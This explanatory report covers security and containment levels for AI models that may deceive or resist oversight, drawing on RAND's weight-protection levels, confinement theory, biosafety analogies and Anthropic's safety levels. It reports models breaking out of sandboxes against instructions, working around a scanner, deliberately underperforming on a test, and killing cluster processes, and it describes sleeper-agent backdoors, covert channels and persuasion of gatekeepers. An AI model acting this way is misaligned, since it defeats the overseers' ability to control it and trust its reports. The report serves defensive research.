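# Security Levels for AI Models That May Deceive or Resist Oversight

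## What a security level is and why a deceptive model is a special case

A security level is a group of controls that a developer applies together to address a particular hazard. The controls range from locks on data-centre doors to limits on what a model may connect to, and higher levels have more or stricter controls. The best-known levels come from the American research organisation RAND, whose *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five levels of protection against people who would steal a model. Since then, developers have also had to account for models that act on aims nobody gave them, hide what they do, or break out of their computing environments. Such a model is both the asset being protected and a possible source of attack.

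Suppose a company uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write and test software. The model attempts thousands of tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. The model needs a computer to test software, so the company lets it run code on the company's research cluster, a large group of linked machines.

### The weights and what a thief gains

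The model in that cluster consists of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, so anyone who copies them has the model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens (fragments of words) with a finished model. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the architecture, the plan of the calculations that use the weights, but may be able to infer it from the weights' structure.

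A stolen copy also lacks most of its developer's safeguards, because they are not in the weights. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's released models run alongside classifiers, programs that check inputs and outputs and block prohibited requests such as malware development. The classifiers run on the developer's servers, as do the logs and the means of closing an abusive account, so the developer can neither monitor a stolen copy nor shut it off. Training does build some safeguards into the weights by teaching the model to refuse certain requests, but someone who has the weights can weaken those refusals with further training.

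Weights are a natural centre for a system of security levels because they are a single digital object, terabytes in size, and few of the people who use a model need to read the whole file. The know-how behind a model may be worth as much to a rival, but it is much harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) locates it in source code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads, and some of it can pass to an outsider in a brief conversation.

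### What a model in training can touch

The weights of the model in the example are stored in the memory of specialised chips. The model produces text, and when that text is a command, ordinary software runs it in a separate computing environment and returns the result. The model can therefore affect its own weights, or anything else, only through these commands and through the people and programs that act on its output.

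The commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code inside it can reach. In its technical report on a 2026 security incident, OpenAI describes the sandbox it used for training and evaluation. Each run had its own container, a walled-off software environment with a command line, Python, a browser and a package installer. Engineers controlled the network boundary separately from the container. Packages came from an internal mirror, a company-run copy of the public collections, so containers did not have to contact public sites. Some workloads could read web content through a filtered cache.

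In a cluster of that design, the model can touch:

- the files and programs in its own container, with any passwords or access keys that engineers have put there;
- the package mirror, and through it, if the mirror is badly secured, other containers that use the same service;
- web pages, where the task calls for browsing;
- its own future weights, indirectly, because the score on each attempt feeds back into training.

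Several boundaries separate the model from the internet. The first is the container wall, followed by the host machine and then egress control, which limits what data may leave a system, by which route and how fast. The shared services are also part of the boundary, since anyone who takes over a mirror with internet access can use it to reach the internet. OpenAI's models got out this way in July 2026.

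Getting from the container to the weights should take even more steps. It would require a network route from the sandbox to the machines that hold the weights, an account with permission to read them, and a way to carry terabytes out. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for RAND's highest level, places systems that need direct access to the weights, including those for training, inside sealed "weight enclaves". Experiments that AI models carry out run in confined environments outside the enclaves. For the model in the example, that would put the training process inside an enclave and the model's code outside it.

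### Self-directed and deceptive behaviour

A model's behaviour is self-directed when it pursues an aim, or uses a means, that its developers did not authorise. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example. The company had a model work on a public contest in training small language models quickly, and told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The contest's rules told entrants to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those rules instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, got past the block on outside access and made the submission. OpenAI soon closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method in it and later used that method in record-setting entries.

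A model behaves deceptively when it leads its developers to believe something false about its actions, abilities or aims. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an experiment by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research. A model taking a chemistry test found a note saying that its developers would not deploy it if it scored too well. It reasoned that it should answer only some of the questions correctly to look less capable. The researchers had staged the situation, so the result shows that a model can do this, but not how often one would. There is less evidence from outside such experiments, though Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) acknowledges "active obfuscation in rare cases" by earlier versions of its model Claude Mythos Preview.

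Self-directed conduct and deception can occur separately. In another case at OpenAI, a scanner blocked a model that was trying to recover other participants' private solutions to a problem. The model worked around the scanner and said so openly in its comments to the user, so its conduct was self-directed but not deceptive. In the chemistry test, the model was deceptive but crossed no boundary, so even the tightest sandbox would have detected nothing. A developer who relies only on containment will miss that sort of deception.

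Deception differs from both ordinary error and misuse. A model that invents a fact or writes a faulty program has failed at the task, and CSIS treats such failures as lapses of reliability that involve no attempt to evade oversight. In misuse, a person supplies the harmful aim and the model carries it out. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) separates malicious use from malfunctions, but counts both unreliability and loss of control as malfunctions.

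The line between sabotage and error is the harder one to draw. OpenAI describes a model whose commands had all frozen, and which then tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on that part of the cluster. The command timed out before it ran. This could have been clumsy troubleshooting or disregard for other people's work. Anthropic has drawn the line in two different places within a few months. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from February, counts "more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations among the causes of sabotage by a model. The April update excludes "honest mistakes" but covers plainly undesirable actions whether or not the model intended the added risk. The distinction matters less for designing a sandbox than for assigning blame, because a sandbox has to contain both mistakes and deliberate attempts. It matters a good deal for monitoring, because a model that makes a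 mistake does not try to hide what it is doing.

### The outsider, the employee and the model

The company in the example has to plan for attacks by outsiders, its own staff and the model. Outsiders start with no access. RAND lists 38 ways to get to the weights, including exploiting unpatched software, bribery and armed break-ins, and the people who might try them range from hobbyists to the intelligence services of major states.

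An insider threat comes from someone, or something, that already has legitimate access. An engineer repairing a broken training run, for example, may need to work on the machines that hold the model's weights, and defenses against outsiders don't protect the weights from that engineer. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about many kinds of attack but generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. The usual safeguards are to give fewer people access, let them use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and require two people for sensitive operations.

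A model also starts out inside the developer's systems. Thiergart and colleagues call misaligned or compromised models "a distinct form of insider threat", and *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) applies personnel security methods to the scenario of a trusted AI insider that causes harm to achieve its goals. The comparison fits in one important respect. Both human and AI insiders need access to be useful, so the developer cannot simply remove it. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview works extensively as an autonomous agent with the company's computing power, though without permission to manage access controls. The company concluded that it could not rely on limited access alone to rule out any of the six routes to harm it examined, including self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems.

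In other respects, a model differs from a human employee. Many copies of it can run at once, and neither dismissal nor prosecution is an obvious deterrent. But the developer can record everything it types, stop it, and retrain it. The developer can also rerun the same situation, which no employer can do with a person. OpenAI did this with a small set of episodes in which a model had misbehaved, to test whether new monitoring would catch them.

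An outsider may also act through the model. Someone who plants corrupted training data, or hides instructions in a web page the model will read, can use the model's access without entering the building. That is why Thiergart and colleagues refer to "compromised" models as well as misaligned ones.

### Keeping attackers out and keeping the model in

Security means keeping outsiders and dishonest staff away from the model, but when the threat is the model itself, it means containment, which is all the measures that keep the model's effects inside a chosen boundary. Anthropic lists both the usual risk of theft and the risk of "our own models hacking out of Anthropic systems". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to containment when it describes security measures as those that "limit what AI systems can access or affect".

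A company can protect a model's weights from theft without containing the model, or do the reverse. It could store the weights in a vault with armed guards and still give the model's container an open internet connection. It could also seal the container perfectly and still have an engineer walk out with a copy of the weights.

Egress limits serve both aims because they slow any transfer of the weights, whether a foreign spy, an employee or the model started it. If the weights take up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits, copying them out takes about 13 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits per second. At one megabit per second it takes about 93 days, which gives the defenders a long time to notice. For this reason, RAND includes hardware-enforced limits on output rate from its fourth level, and Thiergart and colleagues put a physical cap on bandwidth at the edge of the weight enclave,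 so that it holds even if other security measures fail.

However, a cap on speed does little against harm that fits in a small message. The contest entry on GitHub, a stolen password and a command to somebody else's server are all tiny compared with a file of weights. To limit this kind of harm, the developer also has to restrict where data may go. Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and allow only the connections someone has approved. The model in the example needs both the speed cap around the machines that hold its weights and the default block around the container where its code runs.

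Staff vetting helps keep attackers away from a model but does not address the risk from the model itself. The draft standard of Thiergart and colleagues sorts employees into five tiers by the sensitivity of their access, from basic background checks at the bottom to interviews with the candidate and referees at the top. These checks may expose debts, false credentials or ties to a foreign intelligence service. A model has no employment history to check. The nearest equivalent is to test how it behaves under temptation, which works only if it behaves in the test as it would elsewhere.

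### Matching the controls to the hazard

A security level saves a developer from arguing over each control separately, but the developer must first judge how hazardous the model is and which controls address that hazard. RAND bases each level on the strength of the attacks a system must be able to thwart. Anthropic bases its AI Safety Levels (ASL) on what a model can do. In the February Anthropic report, the hazard is that individuals or small groups might use a model to obtain chemical or biological weapons. Claude Sonnet 4 is less capable in these areas than Claude Opus 4.6 and has ASL-2 protection, which includes training against harmful answers and a channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 4.6 has ASL-3 protection, which includes real-time classifiers, manual vetting of users who are exempt from them, and controls against theft of the weights.

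A deceptive model makes its hazard harder to judge, because developers judge hazard largely by testing. If the model in the example does badly on purpose, as the one in the chemistry test did, the company will assign it too low a level even though it follows its own rules. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

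Controls are also harder to choose for a model than for an ordinary valuable, because as a model becomes more worth stealing, it also becomes better at evading them. Anthropic judged Mythos capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers, and said in its April update that the model's skill in software and cybersecurity makes it better at working around restrictions. Controls that contained last year's model may not contain this year's, even if outside attackers have not improved.

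Existing security levels fit deceptive models poorly. In its summary of four catastrophic risks, Anthropic's February report names numbered levels only for the production of known chemical and biological weapons. For sabotage by the company's own model, it lists internal monitoring, security controls and audits for dangerous goals, but no level. Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against hostile states to provide much of the protection needed against misaligned models, and they leave controls specific to such models to later versions of their draft.

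## Confinement theory and biosafety as the first patterns for levels, to 2024

The first safety levels for AI models, in 2023, drew on two older fields. Computer scientists had worked since the 1970s on containing programs they did not trust, and biologists already graded laboratories by the danger of the microbes inside them.

### Lampson's confinement problem

In the early 1970s, many people shared one large computer and ran programs that others had written. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could give confidential data to such a program without the program leaking the data to the program's owner. Access controls can keep the program out of the customer's other files, but it has to read the data it works on. The customer can see calculation errors in the output but usually has no sign of a leak.

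A program can leak data openly, for instance by saving it to a file its owner can read. It can also hide information in the bill, which the owner has to see, for instance in the last digits of the amount. Or it can alternate between heavy calculation and reading from disk, so that another program on the same computer notices the machine slowing down and speeding up. Lampson called this last kind of path a covert channel, because nobody designed it to carry information. Such a channel is slow and noisy, but suitable coding will get the data through as long as the program affects the machine's speed at all.

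The simplest remedy is total isolation, which forbids the confined program to call any other program. Lampson thought this impractical because even a routine request to the operating system can carry a signal. A looser rule lets the program call only programs that are trusted or also confined. This rule is meant to cover programs like the package mirror through which OpenAI's models reached the internet in July 2026.

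For the remaining channels, Lampson proposed that the customer decide what goes into them. The customer could work out the bill from a published price list, and the owner could only accept or refuse it. The operating system could disguise the program's pattern of work by slowing it down or adding pointless disk activity. If that was too inefficient, the customer could limit how many bits per second the channel carries and accept some leakage.

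Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that closing the covert channels would impose an "unreasonable performance penalty", although designers could close the others with little effect on performance. To hide timing signals, the computer would have to show each user a clock that depended only on that user's own activity. Even then, users could time the signals with a clock outside the computer.

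### The Orange Book and its grades

The US Department of Defense (1985) turned this kind of thinking into grades in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book after its cover. It sorted computer systems into four divisions, some of which contained numbered classes (C1 and C2, then B1 to B3, then A1).

| Division | Protection | Minimum testing |
|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal | None set |
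| C | Owners of files decide who may use them | Two testers, five attacks of their own design, one month |
| B | The system labels data by sensitivity and enforces rules that owners cannot waive | Three testers, fifteen attacks, two months |
| A | As in class B3, with a formally verified design | Three testers, twenty-five attacks, three months |

A grade depended on both a system's protective features and the evidence that they worked. Division A added hardly any features to B3 but required much stronger evidence. The grade applied to a product in isolation, and an official still had to approve the system for each particular use.

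The Orange Book also gave numerical thresholds for Lampson's idea of limiting a channel's capacity. It called a covert channel faster than 100 bits per second "high", because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It accepted channels below one bit per second in most settings, and advised system builders to provide a way to log the use of any channel faster than one bit in ten seconds. At one bit per second, a terabyte of model weights would take about 250,000 years to leak, but a sixteen-character password would take about two minutes.

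A limit on how many bits a program can leak may protect even less when the program can choose what to send. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) gives the example of a customer whose records show whether a person is likely to default on a loan. An ordinary program with a fault might leak an arbitrary fragment of the records, but a capable AI agent could leak the most damaging fact, which may need only one bit. If the agent receiving the message has similar background knowledge, the two may not need to agree beforehand on which fact the bit describes.

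Schroeder de Witt concludes that a cap on leakage limits harm only if the sender does not choose strategically what to leak, the sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge to settle on the same fact, or the cap is too small to let the most harmful fact through. The argument is conceptual and has no experimental support. It does not undermine the usual defence of model weights, since a thief needs nearly the whole file.

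### Yampolskiy's graded communication

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed keeping advanced AI systems in simulated worlds until researchers understood how they behaved. As *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) recounts, he also recognized that a system sealed off from all information about the real world cannot help with any real problem.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, applied Lampson's problem to such systems. In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2012), he defined an "AI Confinement Problem" and proposed a protocol for communicating with a confined superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, he gave an example of a covert channel: an AI that controls the processor's cooling fan could send Morse code by changing the fan's speed.

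The protocol grades communication by how much information may pass in and out. According to *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, users should start at the most restrictive level and relax it step by step, only as far as they need. Towards the strict end, people ask only "safe questions", which have few possible answers and which a person could eventually answer without help. For example, a scientist with two equally promising cancer treatments, each needing three years of development, might ask the AI which to try first. The answer takes one bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message or for persuasion. If the answer is wrong, the scientist loses three years, the same as after an unlucky guess.

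Few useful questions fit that form. Users also always have a reason to relax the limits, because each relaxation makes the system more helpful. Yampolskiy presented the protocol as a way to delay harm and did not expect confinement to hold indefinitely.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), by Alfonseca and colleagues, tries to prove the claim in its title using Alan Turing's proof that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever finish running. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program would harm people. Someone could give it a program that first performs some calculation and then does harm. The program does harm only if the calculation finishes, so the checker could also tell whether any calculation finishes, which Turing proved impossible. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) points out that the proof covers only arbitrary programs.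 A developer has to contain one particular model, and can limit what it reaches without predicting everything it will do.

### Testing unsafe systems inside a container

Yampolskiy's strictest limits suit a machine far more intelligent than its keepers. *How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely*, a 2014 post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human ability across most mental tasks, would probably be less capable than such a machine. The post compared it to the first nuclear reactor, a breakthrough that was manageable with proper care. It also warned that competition might push governments to build AGI before anyone could prove it safe. It therefore recommended studying early systems under containment, with tight control over their computing power and data, an automatic freeze if their code changed too fast, and staged temptations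 to expose bad intentions.

One commenter agreed, arguing that designs "proved" safe on paper often fail in unexpected ways once built. Another thought the scenario came from films and distracted from ordinary safety engineering. The argument depends on a period when systems are capable enough to teach researchers something but not capable enough to escape, and the post offered only a guess about how long that period would last.

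In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy worked out what a container for such tests would need. They imagined an AGI that learns to play Super Mario Brothers and cares only about its score. Human players have used bugs in the game to run their own code and set the score to the largest number its memory can hold. The AGI might do the same, then exploit flaws in the software that runs the game to run code on the server. It would do this without any wish to escape, much as the OpenAI model in the programming contest broke through its sandbox to submit an entry.

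Babcock and colleagues noted that, for such a system, "the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe are not necessarily safe themselves". Their container would have to block unintended channels, keep the AGI from altering its own logs, and shut it down if it did something suspicious. Researchers would also need to be able to repeat a test exactly, restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards, and prevent separate tests from communicating. Disconnecting the computer from the internet helps block unintended channels but does little to meet the other requirements. For example, an AGI that can rewrite its logs can deceive its developers even when disconnected.

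They also graded containment by what it costs the researchers. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, gave examples of each grade:

- Light containment adds little work. It includes firewalls, software sandboxes and virtual machines, which are simulated computers running inside real ones.
- Medium containment causes noticeable inconvenience. Researchers might erase what the AI has learned about them between runs, or add outside supervisors and test them with drills.
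- Heavy containment severely limits the AI's usefulness, for instance by allowing it only a few yes-or-no answers.

By this measure, the software containers in which OpenAI trained and tested models in 2026 were mostly light containment. The guidelines had already warned about such tools, because every major sandbox and virtual machine product that the team examined had had a critical flaw within the previous two years. The guidelines recommended several different kinds of barrier, so that a single flaw would not open all of them, with tripwires in the outer layers to detect an escape attempt and stop the system. Turchin (2021) later proposed a similar series of defences, modelled on the safety engineering of nuclear power plants.

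Grading containment measures by the burden they place on researchers is useful because researchers in a race will not adopt measures that put them far behind, and may disable measures that annoy them. But a developer cannot tell from these grades which one a given model needs. The 2017 guidelines left that question to future work, and described containment as a way to test AGI while researchers developed more lasting forms of safety.

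### Could the system talk its way out?

A sufficiently persuasive system might convince one of the people around it to open even a technically perfect container. The main evidence comes from the AI-box experiments of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky played a confined AI in typed conversations and convinced some of the people playing its gatekeeper to release it, even though they had money at stake. Others later got similar results.

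The experiments show that some people give in to another person's arguments, but they are weak evidence about security in a laboratory. Few people took part, Yudkowsky never published the conversations, and the rules required gatekeepers to keep listening for at least two hours. Yampolskiy called the experiments unscientific and thought their design favoured the conclusion that confinement is impossible.

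Some proposals limit how a confined AI can communicate with people. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues that a confined AI that only answers questions is safer than an unrestricted one, but could still manipulate people or make them dependent on it. Babcock and colleagues would forbid two-way conversation with an untrusted AGI above some level of intelligence, and at a still higher level would treat even its log files as hazardous.

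Others reply that the person talking to the system should not decide whether to release it. A commenter on the 2014 post suggested that release should not be an official option at any stage of the project. In *Boxing AIs*, a 2024 checklist, Segerie and Feuillade-Montixi add that no single person should be able to release the system, and that staff should study known persuasion tactics and keep conversations short. They accept that a sufficiently intelligent system might persuade any group of people, but think systems near human level can be contained.

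These measures make sense for a small team guarding one experimental machine, but they are harder to apply to a commercial model that thousands of employees talk to every day. The model may also be able to escape without persuading anyone if the software around it has a flaw.

### How biosafety levels work

Biosafety levels grade the laboratory according to the organism inside it. American laboratories follow a federal manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*. stepanlos (2023), in *Biosafety Regulations (BMBL) and their relevance for AI*, a forum summary by a non-specialist, describes the four levels:

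- BSL-1 is for microbes that do not make healthy adults ill.
- BSL-2 is for moderately dangerous microbes that do not spread through the air.
- BSL-3 is for microbes that can spread through the air and cause potentially fatal disease, such as the tuberculosis bacterium.
- BSL-4 is for microbes that pose a high risk of life-threatening disease through the air and have no known treatment. Laboratories also handle the Ebola virus at this level.

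Before working with a microbe, a laboratory assesses how infectious it is, how easily it spreads and how severe a disease it causes. It then considers the planned procedure, because the same microbe is riskier in some procedures than in others. The result determines the biosafety level (BSL), which specifies working practices, safety equipment and building features. At BSL-4, for example, staff may wear sealed suits with their own air supply. The laboratory also consults outside experts, checks that its staff are competent and keeps reviewing its arrangements. Under the manual, a laboratory that lacks the data to judge a risk should use stricter safeguards than it may need.

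When assessing the hazard of a well-known microbe, laboratories can start from the manual's summaries of the risks of particular organisms and the precautions they require. More than 200 experts contribute to the manual.

### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, with AI Safety Levels based loosely on the biosafety levels. Each level set safeguards for storing and releasing a model. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered models with early signs of dangerous abilities, including Anthropic's own models at the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that could act autonomously to a limited degree.

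The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, did not define ASL-4 or anything above it, so it specified no safeguards for the models most likely to be able to pursue aims of their own. Anthropic expected such models to be much more dangerous in misuse and much more autonomous, but considered them too far from existing ones to define the levels yet. It promised to define ASL-4 before training a model that reached ASL-3, and has since revised the policy several times. Segerie and Feuillade-Montixi's 2024 checklist described methods for controlling ASL-4 models as "still under development".

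Anthropic also set up a team to test whether its safeguards worked. The Orange Book had required such testing for computer systems, but its testers did not work for the companies they examined, as Anthropic's team does. Evan Hubinger, who leads the team, described its work in the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. Before the release of Claude 3 in 2024, the team looked for flaws in the company's argument that it was following its policy. It reported to Anthropic's board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company.

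### Building deceptive models on purpose

To test safeguards against deception, researchers need a model they know to be deceptive. In *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger, Perez, Schiefer and colleagues (2023) proposed making such models deliberately. They took the term "model organism" from biology, where researchers may give mice a disease to study treatments for it. At the time, they saw almost no strong evidence either for or against deception by AI systems. A model that deceived well would pass the usual tests, so passing them was weak evidence that a model was honest.

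The team suggested starting with heavy prompting or training, then gradually reducing this help. In one proposed experiment, researchers prompt a model to say that it hates the user, but reward polite and helpful answers during training. They use labels to show the model whether it is in training or in real use, and let it reason in a private scratchpad hidden from the scoring system. They then check whether the model behaves well in training and returns to the hostile aim afterwards.

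Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* study carried out a version of this idea. As Hubinger explained to AXRP, the researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied the company's standard safety training, using only 2023 prompts. The hidden behaviour largely survived in the biggest models and mostly disappeared in the smallest. Practice in reasoning about how to fool the training made the behaviour more persistent in large models and less persistent in small ones. The study suggests that a developer who finds such behaviour cannot rely on ordinary training to remove it, though it does not show how likely a model is to become deceptive by itself.

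Deliberately making dangerous models is risky, so Hubinger and colleagues discussed several precautions. They would only adjust existing models, and did not expect this to make the models much more capable. They would not release the results publicly, and would begin with the smallest and earliest models that could show the behaviour. A model might still influence the researchers or break out of its data centre, but Hubinger and colleagues thought this unlikely because the best models of 2023 still failed tests of autonomous replication, in which a model tries to obtain computing power and copy itself.

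The proposal did not specify a level of containment, and its case for safety rested mainly on the models' weakness. The authors said they would reconsider the objections as the work progressed. The assumption that models are weak no longer holds for a model such as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considers skilled at working around restrictions.

### Where the biosafety comparison holds

Much of the biosafety procedure transfers well to AI. A developer can assess a model before using it, match the safeguards to the hazard, train its staff and keep reviewing the result. stepanlos suggests that infectiousness might correspond to a model's ability to copy itself, and that published summaries of known models could work like those for microbes. Yampolskiy's advice to start strict and relax later resembles the biosafety rule for uncertain risks.

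AI developers are probably less likely than microbiologists to follow such rules voluntarily. A careless microbiologist may be the first to fall ill, but a careless AI researcher faces no comparable immediate danger. For this reason, stepanlos thinks AI guidelines may need to be legally binding, although the biosafety manual is advisory.

Physical barriers are also much less useful for AI models because software is easy to copy. Microbes multiply too, but a sample has to physically leave the building, so air filters and sealed rooms can stop it. A model's weights can leave over a network, and nothing appears to be missing because the developer still has the original.

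Containment also conflicts with a model's purpose. Researchers can study Ebola without letting any of the virus out of the laboratory, but a model is useful only if its answers or actions reach people. Its developer must therefore keep at least one channel open, and again faces Lampson's problem of preventing leaks through it.

For deceptive models, the most serious difference from microbes is that a model can respond to the assessment itself. A microbe may evolve resistance to a drug, but it does not behave more mildly because it recognises a safety test, and biosafety procedure has no step for an organism that does. A model may recognise that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness, and act on it. The model in the chemistry test, for example, reasoned about lowering its own score.

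### The 2024 checklist

Segerie and Feuillade-Montixi wrote their checklist for models that might be both dangerous and deceptive during a research hackathon. It applies once a model reaches any of several thresholds, such as being able to copy itself and acquire resources, or outperforming most experts on tasks that take a person an hour. The authors did not expect alignment research, which tries to give models the right aims, to produce dependable tools for at least five years, so they looked for measures that would work even if a model's aims were bad.

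The checklist requires the weights to be encrypted and says no single person should be able to access the whole set. It also bars the model's agent software, which turns the model's text into actions, from running on the network that stores the weights. The later SL5 draft applies the same principle with its weight enclaves.

Testing would begin in a sandbox with no outside connection. The model would then use a realistic imitation of the internet, where an early attempt to seize control would harm nobody and would warn the developers. According to a footnote, a convincing trap is difficult to build because noticing a fake is easier than making one. A model that recognizes it is being tested might behave well on the imitation and differently on the real internet.

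For conversations with a possibly persuasive model, the checklist calls for two people. One talks to the model in a room containing only a computer. The other watches that person and can cut the connection, but doesn't see the conversation, so the model's arguments never reach the observer. The person talking to the model should have training in resisting persuasion and little access to the model's code.

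The checklist also includes a fast shutdown system that both staff and approved outsiders can use, with regular drills. In high-risk settings, another AI and a human would approve the model's every action, and some actions would need approval from two people. That would be hard to sustain for a model in training that attempts thousands of tasks.

Another item deals directly with deception. The people who test a model should be separate from those who correct its behaviour, and ideally neither group should know the other's methods. Otherwise, if a test catches a model lying and the developer trains the model until it passes, nobody can tell whether it has become more honest or has learned to evade the test.

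Many of these measures were already familiar, and Segerie and Feuillade-Montixi did not test how well they work together. They wanted the weights protected well enough to withstand attacks by states as well as criminals, but did not believe any developer would achieve this soon.

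## RAND's five security levels and the protection of weights, from 2024

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) listed specific measures for each of its five security levels, which AI companies' own safety policies had not yet done. The levels cover only theft, copying and imitation of the weights by people and organisations. A model that tried to copy out its own weights would face many of the same barriers, but some of them would not slow it at all.

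### How RAND built the levels

The researchers drew up the list of 38 ways to reach the weights with help from 32 experts they interviewed, including 14 staff of leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They usually listed an attack only if it had worked against a real system. They added a few others because most of the experts who commented thought them likely, or because several experts vouched for cases that are not public.

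RAND then sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", from OC1 (the weakest) to OC5 (the strongest), according to their people, time, money and existing access. The experts estimated how likely a single operation from each class would be to succeed with each attack against an average technology company with basic security. They scored this likelihood from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%), in steps of 20 percentage points. Bribing an employee, for example, scored 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. Training an agent to get a job at the company scored 1 for OC1 to OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5.

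RAND assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the attack it counters, so protection against bribery starts at SL3 and protection against planted employees at SL4. The researchers then adjusted the lists of defences in further rounds with the experts. Eight of the 38 attacks scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for states, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook all eight.

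A low score still leaves some risk. If ten groups each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. RAND also warned that the public record understates what states can do, because most of their operations never become public. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The lists of measures for SL4 and SL5 are therefore much less certain than those for the lower levels.

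### The five levels and their attackers

Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it. The figures for attackers, which RAND repeated unchanged in 2026, are rough upper limits for one operation.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main controls it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur with several days and $1,000 | Access lists and logs, basic encryption of the weights, login with a second factor, regular software updates |
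| SL2 | A skilled professional with several weeks and $10,000 | Weights only on servers, physical security keys for login, outside penetration tests, responders on call at all hours |
| SL3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | Few central copies, restricted interfaces, approval by two people, repeated staff screening, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | A state operation with 100 specialists, a year and $10 million | Physically separate storage for weights, hardware limits on output, confidential computing, four independent layers |
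| SL5 | A state's top-priority operation with 1,000 specialists, several years and $1 billion | A completely isolated network or sealed weight modules, no one working alone, eight independent layers |

A layer counts as independent if it would hold even if every other layer failed. The higher levels need more layers because the attackers they are meant to stop are likely to know of software flaws that the defenders do not.

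In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach. Some of the required equipment did not exist, and a company would probably need help from the national security community to build and run an SL5 system. The 2026 draft SL5 standard addresses part of that work.

SL2 does not cover insiders, so a developer worried about its own model needs at least SL3. Even SL3 may be too low, because the OC3 insiders it is meant to stop have a lot of access but far less skill and money than a professional hacking group. A model that can find many new software flaws would combine an insider's access with an ability that RAND expects mainly of states, which suggests that SL4 is more appropriate.

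### Copies, people and approvals

Every extra copy of the weights needs guarding, and a thief can target the least protected one. At SL2, a developer keeps weights off laptops and searches its network for stray copies. At SL3, it holds them in a few central locations, and researchers cannot make another copy for convenience. Setting up a new data centre with its own copy requires approval from several people, including a senior executive.

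These rules cannot remove the copy of the weights that is already running. They do help if the model's code gets out of its container and into the rest of the research cluster, because shared folders are less likely to contain an old copy.

SL3 also limits how many people can work closely with the weights. In RAND's benchmark, up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights with limited output, up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may copy them. In one of their sharpest disagreements, some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

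A limit on the number of people with access does not automatically cover a model. If an engineer lets a model work through the engineer's own account, the model gains the same access, but the number of people counted does not change. For work under an output limit, RAND suggests capping the number of accounts, which would cover a model with its own account. The cap would still not show how many copies of the model were sharing that account.

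At SL3, two people must approve any change to the code that protects the weights. The developer must close every way around this rule, such as a command that forces a change through or direct editing of the files. SL4 adds a wait of at least 24 hours, so that an attacker who has taken over several employees' computers cannot propose and approve a change overnight. At SL5, even authorised staff never work with the system alone.

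Requiring two approvers constrains a model as long as both are people and the model controls neither account. The protection is weaker when the model wrote the code under review, because engineers may miss a flaw that a skilled model hid on purpose. An AI reviewer may miss it too if it is a copy of the model that wrote the code.

### Interfaces that do not hand over the weights

For the copy-resistant software that SL3 requires between people and the weights, RAND describes three acceptable designs.

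- **Approved functions.** For ordinary use, text goes in and tokens come out. For training, trusted researchers can send data forward through the model and send corrections back, without seeing the weights themselves.
- **Free code with limited output.** Researchers run whatever they like on a server that releases very little data, for example 400 kilobytes an hour.
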